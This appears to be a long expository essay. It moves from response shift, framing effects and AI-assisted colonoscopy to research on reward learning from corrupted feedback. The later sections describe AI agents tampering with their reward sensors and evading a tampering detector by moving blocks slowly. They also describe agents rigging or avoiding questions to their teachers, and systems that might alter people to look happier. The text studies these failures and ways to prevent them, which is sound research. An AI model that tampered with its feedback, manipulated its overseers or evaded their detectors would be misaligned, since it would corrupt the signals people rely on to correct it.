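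Researchers usually detect recalibration with the then-test. After treatment, patients rate how they are now and how they were before treatment, using their current standard for both. Researchers compare this new rating of their earlier state with the one they gave before treatment.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary patient called Bill, who sees his doctor six months after prostate surgery. Bill rates his health at 5 out of 10 and says that, looking back, it was 9 before the operation. But his file shows that he rated it 3 at the time. The conventional calculation finds an improvement of 2 points, while the then-test finds a decline of 4:

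$$\underbrace{5-3}_{\text{conventional change}}=\underbrace{(5-9)}_{\text{then-test change}}+\underbrace{(9-3)}_{\text{apparent response shift}}$$

The last term is meant to measure how far Bill's scale has moved, and part of it probably does. He says that before the operation he didn't know how bad the symptoms could get. But he had also forgotten how anxious he used to be until the doctor read out the old notes. The 6 points therefore combine a change of scale with forgetting, and these three scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

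Besides forgetting, recall bias can arise because people reconstruct the past from what they think should have happened. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes* studied people without teeth who received dentures. After three months, their quality of life had improved compared with their then-test ratings, but there was no treatment effect compared with their original ratings. The patients may have come to understand better how bad life without teeth had been, or they may have assumed that good dentures must have helped and rated their earlier quality of life lower to match. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) studied how cancer patients arrive at their then-test answers, and they state their conclusion in their title, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*.

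### Describing the same operation in two ways

A doctor can also change a patient's answer by wording the choice differently. In 1982 Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky asked outpatients, doctors and business students to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of 100 patients would survive, while others read how many would die.

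| | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |
| Dead during or soon after treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Dead within one year | 32 | 23 |
| Dead within five years | 66 | 78 |

The top and bottom halves of the table contain the same information, but 18% chose radiation when they read the survival figures and 44% did when they read the mortality figures. Surgery carries an immediate risk, which seems to have worried people more when they read that 10 out of 100 patients die than when they read that 90 survive. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

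Giving people both sets of figures doesn't guarantee a neutral answer. In a later experiment, *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people who read the survival figures, alone or with the mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than people who read only the mortality figures. A doctor or a piece of software describing the options can push the patient's choice in either direction without saying anything false.

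### Endoscopists who work with AI

The examples so far show measurers disturbing patients, but a tool can also disturb the measurer. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, which could leave endoscopists less able to find adenomas unaided.

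Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. A trial was already under way, so the AI was on for some days and off for others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without AI in the three months after. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

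If the AI caused this decline, it also lowered the baseline against which the AI is judged. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, which looks like an improvement on 22.4% but is lower than the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way, because the same doctors also performed the control group's examinations.

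However, this was an observational study, and something else could have lowered detection. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors or different patients could explain why the detection rate was lower even when the AI was on, although that difference was not statistically reliable. Two of the clinics also had unusually high detection rates at the start, which may have returned to normal.

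Doctors may also have changed what they pay attention to. In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that endoscopists who rely on AI to spot polyps might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

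The largest direct follow-up found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for changes in their patients, the study found no reliable difference between their rates before and after AI.

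The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of vigilance may disappear once doctors stop using AI for good. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced endoscopists also includes a real decline, from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they had gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

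*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found that unaided detection did not fall over three years at a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. But in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that doctors in the rooms without AI had found more of the dangerous growths. They suggested that the AI draws attention to trivial growths. If so, a good detection rate would no longer show that a doctor examines the bowel carefully. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers said the numbers were small (31 invasive cancers found without AI and 16 with it). They thought unmeasured differences between the patients more likely explained the gap, since AI mainly helps with small growths and these cancers averaged 20 mm.

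A study of American veterans' hospitals avoids the problem of a spoiled control group because it randomised whole hospitals. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 hospitals that received AI, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The measured benefit of AI is therefore unlikely to be due only to deskilled doctors in the control group. The study did not test how well the doctors with AI would perform without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study.

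### Which remedies need an independent second measurement

Ambulatory monitoring works because it provides a second measurement of the same quantity, taken without the doctor present. Blinding assessors from the start makes a second measurement unnecessary. If an assessor was not blinded, the only good way to find out how much they exaggerated is to have a blinded colleague judge the same patients.

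The then-test relies on the memory of the person whose scale may have changed, so it isn't an independent second measurement. Bill's old notes are better evidence of his earlier symptoms, but they can't show how much those symptoms would matter to him now. Similarly, repeating a question with different wording can't show which answer to trust.

Endoscopists don't know how many adenomas they overlooked. A laboratory can test only the growths a doctor finds, so a second doctor has to examine the same patient to check for missed ones. Nobody else can check what a person wants in this way. The closest substitutes are records from before the system arrived and answers the person gives to someone else, and both still come from that person.

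## What can be learned from corrupted feedback

A second reading helps only if it doesn't share the fault of the first. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when a learner can recover the truth from readings that may be false. Their corrupt-reward MDP adds a corruption function to the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, but the learner sees only the observed reward

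$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R(s))$$

where C_s is the corruption in that state. In an honest state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum whatever the true reward is. Going back to the shower doesn't help, because every visit produces the same false reading. A deceived supervisor who gives full marks fits the same model, since the supervisor's beliefs are part of the state.

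### Why some assumption is necessary

Everitt and colleagues first proved a "no free lunch" theorem: without limits on the corruption, no learner can do well in every world. They measured performance by regret, the true reward a learner misses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

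The proof takes any world and builds its mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first turns its input around, so that it gives C_s(1 − x) where the original gave C_s(x). The two reversals cancel:

$$C_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big) = C_s(R(s))$$

A learner sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it averages a true reward of 0.8 per step in one world, it averages 0.2 in the other. If each world has a state worth 1 where an informed agent could stay, the learner must earn at least 0.5 less per step than that agent in one of the two worlds. The robot can't tell whether the shower reading is false and the reading for baking cakes is true, or the other way round.

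Much milder corruption can cause the same problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which a learner watches an expert through a noisy channel. Suppose the record shows the expert choosing A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The expert may always choose A, with noise changing a fifth of the choices to B, or the channel may be perfect and the expert may choose B a fifth of the time. If the learner doesn't know how noisy the channel is, it can't tell which explanation is true, however long the record is.

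### Knowing about the corruption is not enough

A careful learner might treat observed rewards only as evidence about true ones. Everitt and colleagues tested this idea on a Bayesian agent that allows for corruption and maximises expected true reward. They made its task easier by assuming that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high rewards. In the worst case, its regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt.

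Suppose an agent visits ten states and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. It knows that at most two states are corrupt. If it thinks corruption is unlikely, it will settle in the state that shows 1.0. But it would have seen the same ten numbers if corruption had swapped the readings of the best and worst states. In that case it stays forever in a state worth 0.1 and loses 0.9 at every step. Different prior beliefs might lead it to prefer the state that shows 0.9, but that reading could also be false.

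This is a worst case, and an agent with accurate prior beliefs will usually do better. However, an agent that seeks high readings tends to choose states where something has inflated the reading, such as the shower, so it encounters corrupt states more often than it would by choosing at random.

An agent can partly protect itself from corrupt rewards by quantilising, which means picking at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. In the example with swapped readings, an agent that picks among the top five readings averages a true reward of 0.62, while one that picks the highest reading gets 0.1. When nothing is corrupt, the quantilising agent averages 0.8 instead of 1.0. Quantilising works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but the agent still never learns which readings were false.

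### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a state inflates its own reward, the agent gets no evidence that the reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there what they think of robots standing in showers.

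With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if each one meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe its reward from a safe state, where the designers have ruled out corruption.
- The agent can observe its reward from more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupt.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most q of the 2q + 1 observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right and agree with each other.

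The paper illustrates the advantage with two states, each worth 0 or 1. At most one is corrupt. Each pair in the table lists the rewards of state 1 and state 2, in that order, and a question mark means the agent can't see that reward.

| | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

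With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because both states would have to be corrupt to produce these readings. The truth could still be (1, 1) if only state 1 is corrupt, or (0, 0) if only state 2 is. With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the truth is (0, 1), because any other answer would require both states to give false reports, which it knows is impossible.

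Two viewpoints were enough here because they agreed. If they had disagreed, the agent would have known that one was corrupt but not which. A third viewpoint guarantees an answer, which is why the general condition requires more than 2q viewpoints.

The theorem also helps compare ways of learning values. An agent that learns from stories can hear about almost any situation from almost anywhere, and a supervisor can evaluate past situations once the agent is back in a secure laboratory. Everitt and colleagues concluded that both methods could overcome faulty sensors under reasonably realistic assumptions. They were less optimistic about inferring preferences from what a person does in the agent's current state. In their example, the agent misperceives a person's actions in one state and wrongly concludes that the person wants to stay there. No other state provides evidence about the person's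 wishes, so the agent never discovers its mistake.

These results suit a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is and not on what it asks, but people's errors often depend on the question. Someone who overrates flattering answers will probably do so in both the laboratory and the kitchen. If every viewpoint is corrupt in the same way, the agent sees the same feedback it would see if none were corrupt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that feedback from irrational or mistaken people probably requires different assumptions.

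### When three raters count as one

Suppose a chatbot convinces someone that a false claim is true, and the person then rates three answers that repeat the claim. The same false belief corrupts all three ratings, so they aren't independent observations. Asking three people doesn't help if they all learned the claim from the same chatbot.

The 2q condition requires a reliable upper limit on how many observers are wrong. The observers don't have to be independent, but a shared cause can push the number past that limit by misleading everyone at once. If each of three raters has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but one misleading article determines whether all three are wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding a hundred more readers of the article doesn't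 improve it.

A more sophisticated learner could try to estimate how much to trust each expert. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each expert a trust value, which replaces β in the Boltzmann model but can also be negative, and estimates it together with the reward. The learner accepts an expert's answers if the trust value is positive, ignores them if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative. An expert who is always wrong is therefore as useful as one who is always right. But flipping the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the mirror-image problem returns.

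Hosseini and colleagues' method starts by trusting all experts equally, so the majority decides the direction of the first reward estimate. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who favoured the worse option, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three who favoured the worse option, it never found the right reward and learned to reverse the reliable expert's answers. In tests with ten experts, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered misleading ones, but did no better than chance when the numbers were equal. Hosseini and colleagues describe this as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee."

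The other option is to find a modern equivalent of the safe state. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, studied ratings whose error rate varies from one answer to the next, which a learner generally can't work out from the noisy ratings alone. They set aside 5% of the training data as a clean sample and used it to estimate two rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a rater marks a good answer as bad, and ν, the chance that a rater marks a bad answer as good. Given these rates, the true share of good answers follows from the observed share:

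$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share}-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If raters reject 30% of good answers and accept 10% of bad ones, an observed approval rate of 50% means that about 67% of the answers are good. This true rate can't be recovered when the two error rates add up to 100%, because raters are then equally likely to approve good and bad answers.

On a dataset of safety ratings, a reward model trained on the noisy labels explained 65% of the variation in the clean test labels. With the correction, it explained 80%, compared with 77% for the best of 20 rival methods. A chatbot trained with the corrected reward model also did better on tests of harmful behaviour. Pan and colleagues created the noise by flipping labels in existing datasets, and treated the original labels as correct. If the original raters shared a bias, the method would reproduce it. A clean sample collected in practice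 has the same weakness, so a company that wants to detect its chatbot's influence should take the sample from people who haven't been using it.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Decoupling can also stop an agent from learning to corrupt its own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops a method from a 2014 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A supervisor scores how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, and the agent tries to get the highest score one step at a time. At each step, the agent draws two actions separately from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other.

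Suppose an agent can either tidy a room, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score it receives. If it always asks about the action it has just taken, tidying scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose it chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, each at random with equal odds. Half the time it will have just pressed the button, which adds an average of 5 points to the score of whichever action it asks about. Tidying then averages 6 and pressing the button averages 5, so the agent learns to prefer tidying without being told that the button corrupts the scores.

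The general proof relies on the same cancellation. If an action adds c to the score, c depends on the action taken, while the policy update depends on the action k that the agent asked about. Because the agent draws them separately, the corruption contributes nothing to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)] = 0$$

where π(k) is the probability that the policy gives to action k. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must always add up to 1.

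Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulator that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
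| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

With decoupling, the agent tampered about as often as one whose feedback was secure, which disturbed the blocks only by accident. But most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time, which gave the agent no reason to plan a route to the blocks. Without decoupling, it still moved them when it happened to pass by. In a second version of the algorithm, decoupling similarly reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

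The detector had caught every case of tampering by another agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval scores in these experiments came from a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, and no human took part. A human supervisor would have to judge actions without seeing their results, which is harder than judging what happened.

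The proof also assumes that corruption changes the score of every possible question by the same amount. A rater in a good mood who gives everything two extra points satisfies this assumption, but a rater who has come to enjoy flattery doesn't, because they give higher scores specifically to flattering answers. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own scores "self-aggrandizing" and say the assumption is probably too strong for many real settings. Kumar and colleagues intended the blocks to represent changes in a user's preferences as well as broken equipment, but this proof covers only changes that affect every score equally.

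Later work kept the idea of optimising one step at a time. *MONA* (2025) adds an overseer's estimate of an action's future value to its immediate reward, then trains the agent to maximise the total for that step alone. The agent gets no extra reward when a multi-step plan succeeds, so it has no reason to prepare one that the overseer wouldn't understand. It can still exploit errors in the overseer's judgement of a single step, which the paper describes as an easier problem to address.

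### Testing for a biased user

In the cases so far, feedback was corrupted between the person's judgement and the learner. A person can also misread their own experience and then make sincere choices based on that misreading. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system could detect when this happens. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with some unknown probability, and learns from the results. The system sees which options the user picks but not whether they succeed.

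A user might notice 75% of successes and mistake 15% of failures for successes. An option that really succeeds 60% of the time would then seem to succeed 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 51% of the time. An unbiased user would make choices with exactly the same probabilities in a world where each option's real success rate matched the rate the biased user perceives. An observer who sees only choices therefore cannot distinguish the two users, however many choices it sees, and classifiers trained on simulated choices were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the real results could tell them apart. Mistaking the biased user for the unbiased one can be serious, since a user who recognises only 30% of successes and takes 80% of failures for successes will come to prefer the worst option.

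Biechy and colleagues then studied confirmation bias, in which users are more likely to reinterpret an option's failure as a success when they already expect it to work. This bias can keep them choosing a poor option forever. After 1,000 rounds in one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by choosing worse options.

The system can detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users give up on the option, while biased users explain the failures away and keep choosing it. When the system could force users to pick the option, it needed about 16 rounds to classify them with 95% accuracy. When it had to wait for them to pick it themselves, it needed about 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

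The proof that watching fails applies to fixed error rates, and the successful test of interventions applies to confirmation bias, so the two results don't show that interventions reveal what watching can't. Nobody knows yet whether watching alone could detect confirmation bias. For fixed error rates, forced failures reveal nothing if the user never mistakes a failure for a success, because biased and unbiased users then perceive the forced failures identically. If the user sometimes does make that mistake, the two users no longer match exactly, but the paper doesn't establish how reliably forced failures would tell them apart.

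The simulations also assume that the system knows how people learn. Real users may stick with a failing option out of habit, or because they correctly believe that it normally works. Data from many users doesn't necessarily help, since a population of biased users can look like an unbiased population in different circumstances.

The test can harm unbiased users, who pass by learning from the fabricated failures and so come away with a false belief about an option that may have been good for them. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users and that developers should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend low-stakes tests in which users consent and see contrary evidence they can check, but haven't tested how well this would work.

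## Why a learner may steer what it is taught

The robot in the shower came across its faulty sensor by accident, but some learners have a reason to create such faults. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an AI system that would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) acknowledged that such a system might alter people to make them look happier. A drawing in the book shows an AI agent that is rewarded for useful work, then performs brain surgery on the person it works for so that it gets the reward whether it helps or not.

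### Observing first and acting later

Hibbard's later design separates learning from acting. One system only watches people and builds a model of them and their world. To build an accurate model, it also has to see the effects of actions, so many separate assistants, each talking with only one person, act in its place. Hibbard proved that the observing system would report its model accurately. The model's score depends only on events before the report, so a false report can't improve it.

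A second system then uses the model to choose actions. It asks simulated people to rate each possible future from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings. If they answered as the people they would become in that future, the old flaw would return, because the system could choose a future in which it had altered them. Hibbard therefore has a simulation of each person as they are today explore the future and rate it. Someone who refuses an addictive drug reasons in a similar way, judging life as an addict by what they care about now. The system counts ratings only from people who exist when it makes its plan, so it has no reason to create people who are easy to please. People who die count as zero, because dropping them from the average could reward the system for the deaths of dissatisfied people.

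But Hibbard also thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by outdated values, and asked whether anyone would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. The system must therefore relearn people's values from time to time. A system that maximises today's estimate of human values has a reason to prevent a revision, a problem Armstrong called motivated value selection. Armstrong also described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Hibbard would make the revisions part of the system's definition instead of an action it chooses. He accepted that a system might still try to remove them, and then proposed a more elaborate design to prevent this.

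Keeping learning and acting apart also has a practical drawback. A system that asks its users questions when it is uncertain has to mix the two, as Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, points out.

### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. They define a learning process very broadly. A history h is the full record of what the agent did and observed, and a learning process is any rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) once the history is complete. An agent that maximises the reward it expects to end up with looks for the policy π with the highest value of

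$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

The history h appears twice in the inner sum. It determines how well the agent did, through R(h), and which goal the agent concludes it should have had, through P(R | h). The agent can therefore raise its value either by doing well at a goal or by bringing about a history that makes an easy goal look like the right one.

In the main example, a child wants to know whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking is easier, so it gives a reward of 10, while medicine gives 1. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the child already believes about its parents.

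| The child's belief about its parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

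A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the expected conclusion. In symbols, the average

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

must be the same reward function for every policy, and this must also hold from any point partway through a history. The child with disagreeing parents fails this test. It can choose its own career by choosing whom to ask, and since asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father 1, it asks the mother.

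A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's conclusion depends only on facts that its actions can't change. Armstrong and colleagues write μ for a possible world, meaning a complete account of how the environment would respond to anything the agent might do. An uninfluenceable process has a rule that links worlds to reward functions, and the history serves only as evidence about which world is the real one:

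$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and asking either of them reveals it, but when they answer independently, no such fact exists. In the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the rule would have to assign banking with certainty for a child who asks the mother and medicine for a child who asks the father, and it can't assign both. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested a comparison with treatment effects. The agent's choice has no average effect on the conclusion in an unriggable process, and no effect in any individual case in an uninfluenceable one.

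The balance between independent parents is also easily upset. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a child who finds one parent's diary before asking. If the mother's diary raises her chance of saying "banker" to 80%, and the father's chance stays at 50%, the child can push the result towards banking by asking the mother. A diary doesn't give the child this power when the parents agree, because it changes the child's expectations of both equally.

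### Procedures that only look like learning

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because someone gathering evidence about a fact can't expect the evidence to move their belief in a direction chosen beforehand. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an informal introduction to the theory, illustrates this with a coin that decides which of two goals an agent has. If the agent looks at the coin, it becomes certain of its goal, but before it looked, both goals were equally likely. If it turns the coin over by hand, it also becomes certain, but it chooses which goal that will be.

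The same article gives a less obvious example, in which an AI system has to learn whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. A sensible plan is to find out which guard is truthful and then accept that guard's answer. But if the system is almost sure that the red guard is truthful and would probably say cake, and death is much easier to provide, it does better by never becoming sure, or by forcing the red guard to say death before it asks the official question.

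Asking one guard at random and accepting the answer would be a proper learning process, even though the answer is wrong half the time. The system learns what that guard says, which is a fact about the world. Unriggability therefore rules out only one way of failing to learn what people want, and doesn't guarantee that a system is learning it.

### Pointless questions and missing ones

Armstrong and colleagues turned the career example into a simulation on a four-by-three grid. The father is one step west of the agent's starting square and the mother two steps east. A pile of money lies just to the north, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope just to the south, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and if it visits neither, it gives each career half weight.

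This agent was compared with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her, whether or not it goes. What she would say also defines the true score in this table.

| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
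| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Either, but both the same | Visits the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent can predict the mother's answer perfectly, but its rule counts the answer only after the agent has received it. The agent therefore takes a five-step detour to the mother and back, while the counterfactual agent reaches the money in one step.

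The second case is more worrying because the agent refuses to ask. Both parents would say doctor, so asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. If it stays ignorant, half its weight remains on banking, and taking the money appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The money is worth nothing to a doctor, so the agent actually gets −0.1. The process is riggable even though the parents agree completely, because the agent can choose not to consult either of them.

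In the third case, the ordinary agent visits the father because he is closer. It expects to score 9.7 if he says banker and 0.7 if he says doctor, an average of 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, and the agent then scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

That last figure depends on treating the mother as right. If the father's answer defined the true score, the ordinary agent would get its full 5.2. The agent would refuse to ask either way, since it ignores what both parents would have told it.

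The agents found their policies with Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, in a world with only 36 states. An agent can learn to avoid a question without understanding manipulation, but it must be able to predict its teachers' answers, which was possible here because the parents followed a script. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related point about systems trained to answer questions honestly. Honesty may still be the best strategy if the people who judge the answers make random mistakes, but a system that learns what causes those mistakes may gain by exploiting them.

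### Losing whichever goal is right

Suppose asking the mother also costs 1 point, the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor. The child's reward is then:

| | Asks the mother | Asks the father |
|---|---|---|
| If banking is the right goal | 9 | 10 |
| If medicine is the right goal | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 point more than asking the mother, whichever goal is right. But a child who asks the mother ends up with banking as its goal and gets 9 points, while one who asks the father ends up with medicine and gets 1. The child therefore asks the mother, accepting a guaranteed loss under either goal to end up with the easier one.

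Armstrong and colleagues proved that only a riggable learning process can lead an agent to choose policy Y over policy X when X's worst result beats Y's best under every candidate goal. For each goal, take a number between those two results. In an unriggable process, both policies lead to the same expected goal, so the average of these numbers is the same for both. X's expected reward is above that average and Y's is below it, so an agent that maximises expected reward will never choose Y.

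They also proved that every riggable process can cause a guaranteed loss if someone changes which reward functions the agent is choosing between. In any riggable process, at some moment two actions lead to different expected goals. The proof builds rewards that follow the table's pattern, in which one action scores a point lower under every goal but leads to the goal with the higher score.

A riggable process with its original rewards may therefore never produce such a loss. In the career example, it produced none until the extra cost appeared. Designers still have reason for concern because they don't yet know the rewards when they set up a system to learn values, so they can't check whether those rewards are harmless.

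### Winning at chess by losing

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its reward function then favours a win for its own side. Before the toss, the agent may choose to swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded for losing. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps and does the opposite of what its designers intended.

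An impatient agent could exploit the same gap. If a person is equally likely to choose either of two goals next week, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a coin today leaves the expected conclusion unchanged. But the agent gains a week to pursue a settled goal, and the person loses any say in the choice.

Requiring an uninfluenceable process gives designers less protection against both problems than it might seem to. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same behaviour, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the equivalence by replacing two parents who have independent opinions about their child's career with a single ghost that has one opinion and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child observes the same answers with the same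 probabilities, but its conclusion now depends on the ghost's opinion, which it can't change. The chess player's process also has such a counterpart, and an agent that used it would still swap its goals.

Making a learning process uninfluenceable does not necessarily protect people. Consider a system that treats smiles as its reward, in the spirit of Hibbard's first proposal, and never revises this goal. Its process is trivially uninfluenceable, since no action can change a goal fixed from the start. But the system still has an incentive to drug people into smiling. To protect people as well, designers would have to make sure that the goal doesn't reward changes to a person's mind.

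### What someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to a new agent about a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope:

- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward that will be in this envelope in an hour.
- Maximise the reward that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had not turned you on.

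The agent can't change what somebody wrote an hour ago. The instruction about the coming hour is riggable, because the agent can write the message itself. It could also write a message under the last instruction, but that message would not be evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

The general method replaces the agent's actual behaviour with a fixed policy π₀. For each possible world, the designers' rule works out which histories that policy would produce and what the original process would have concluded from them:

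$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h)$$

In the grid simulation, the fixed policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent gained nothing by asking a pointless question or avoiding an unwelcome one.

The method requires an estimate of what a person would have said without the system's influence. This is easy when a parent's answer is part of a simulated world, but for a real person it is as hard as estimating the inaction baseline. The estimate also becomes less certain over time. A system might predict its user's uninfluenced answer fairly well on the first morning, but after ten years together there may be little evidence about the person that its actions haven't affected.

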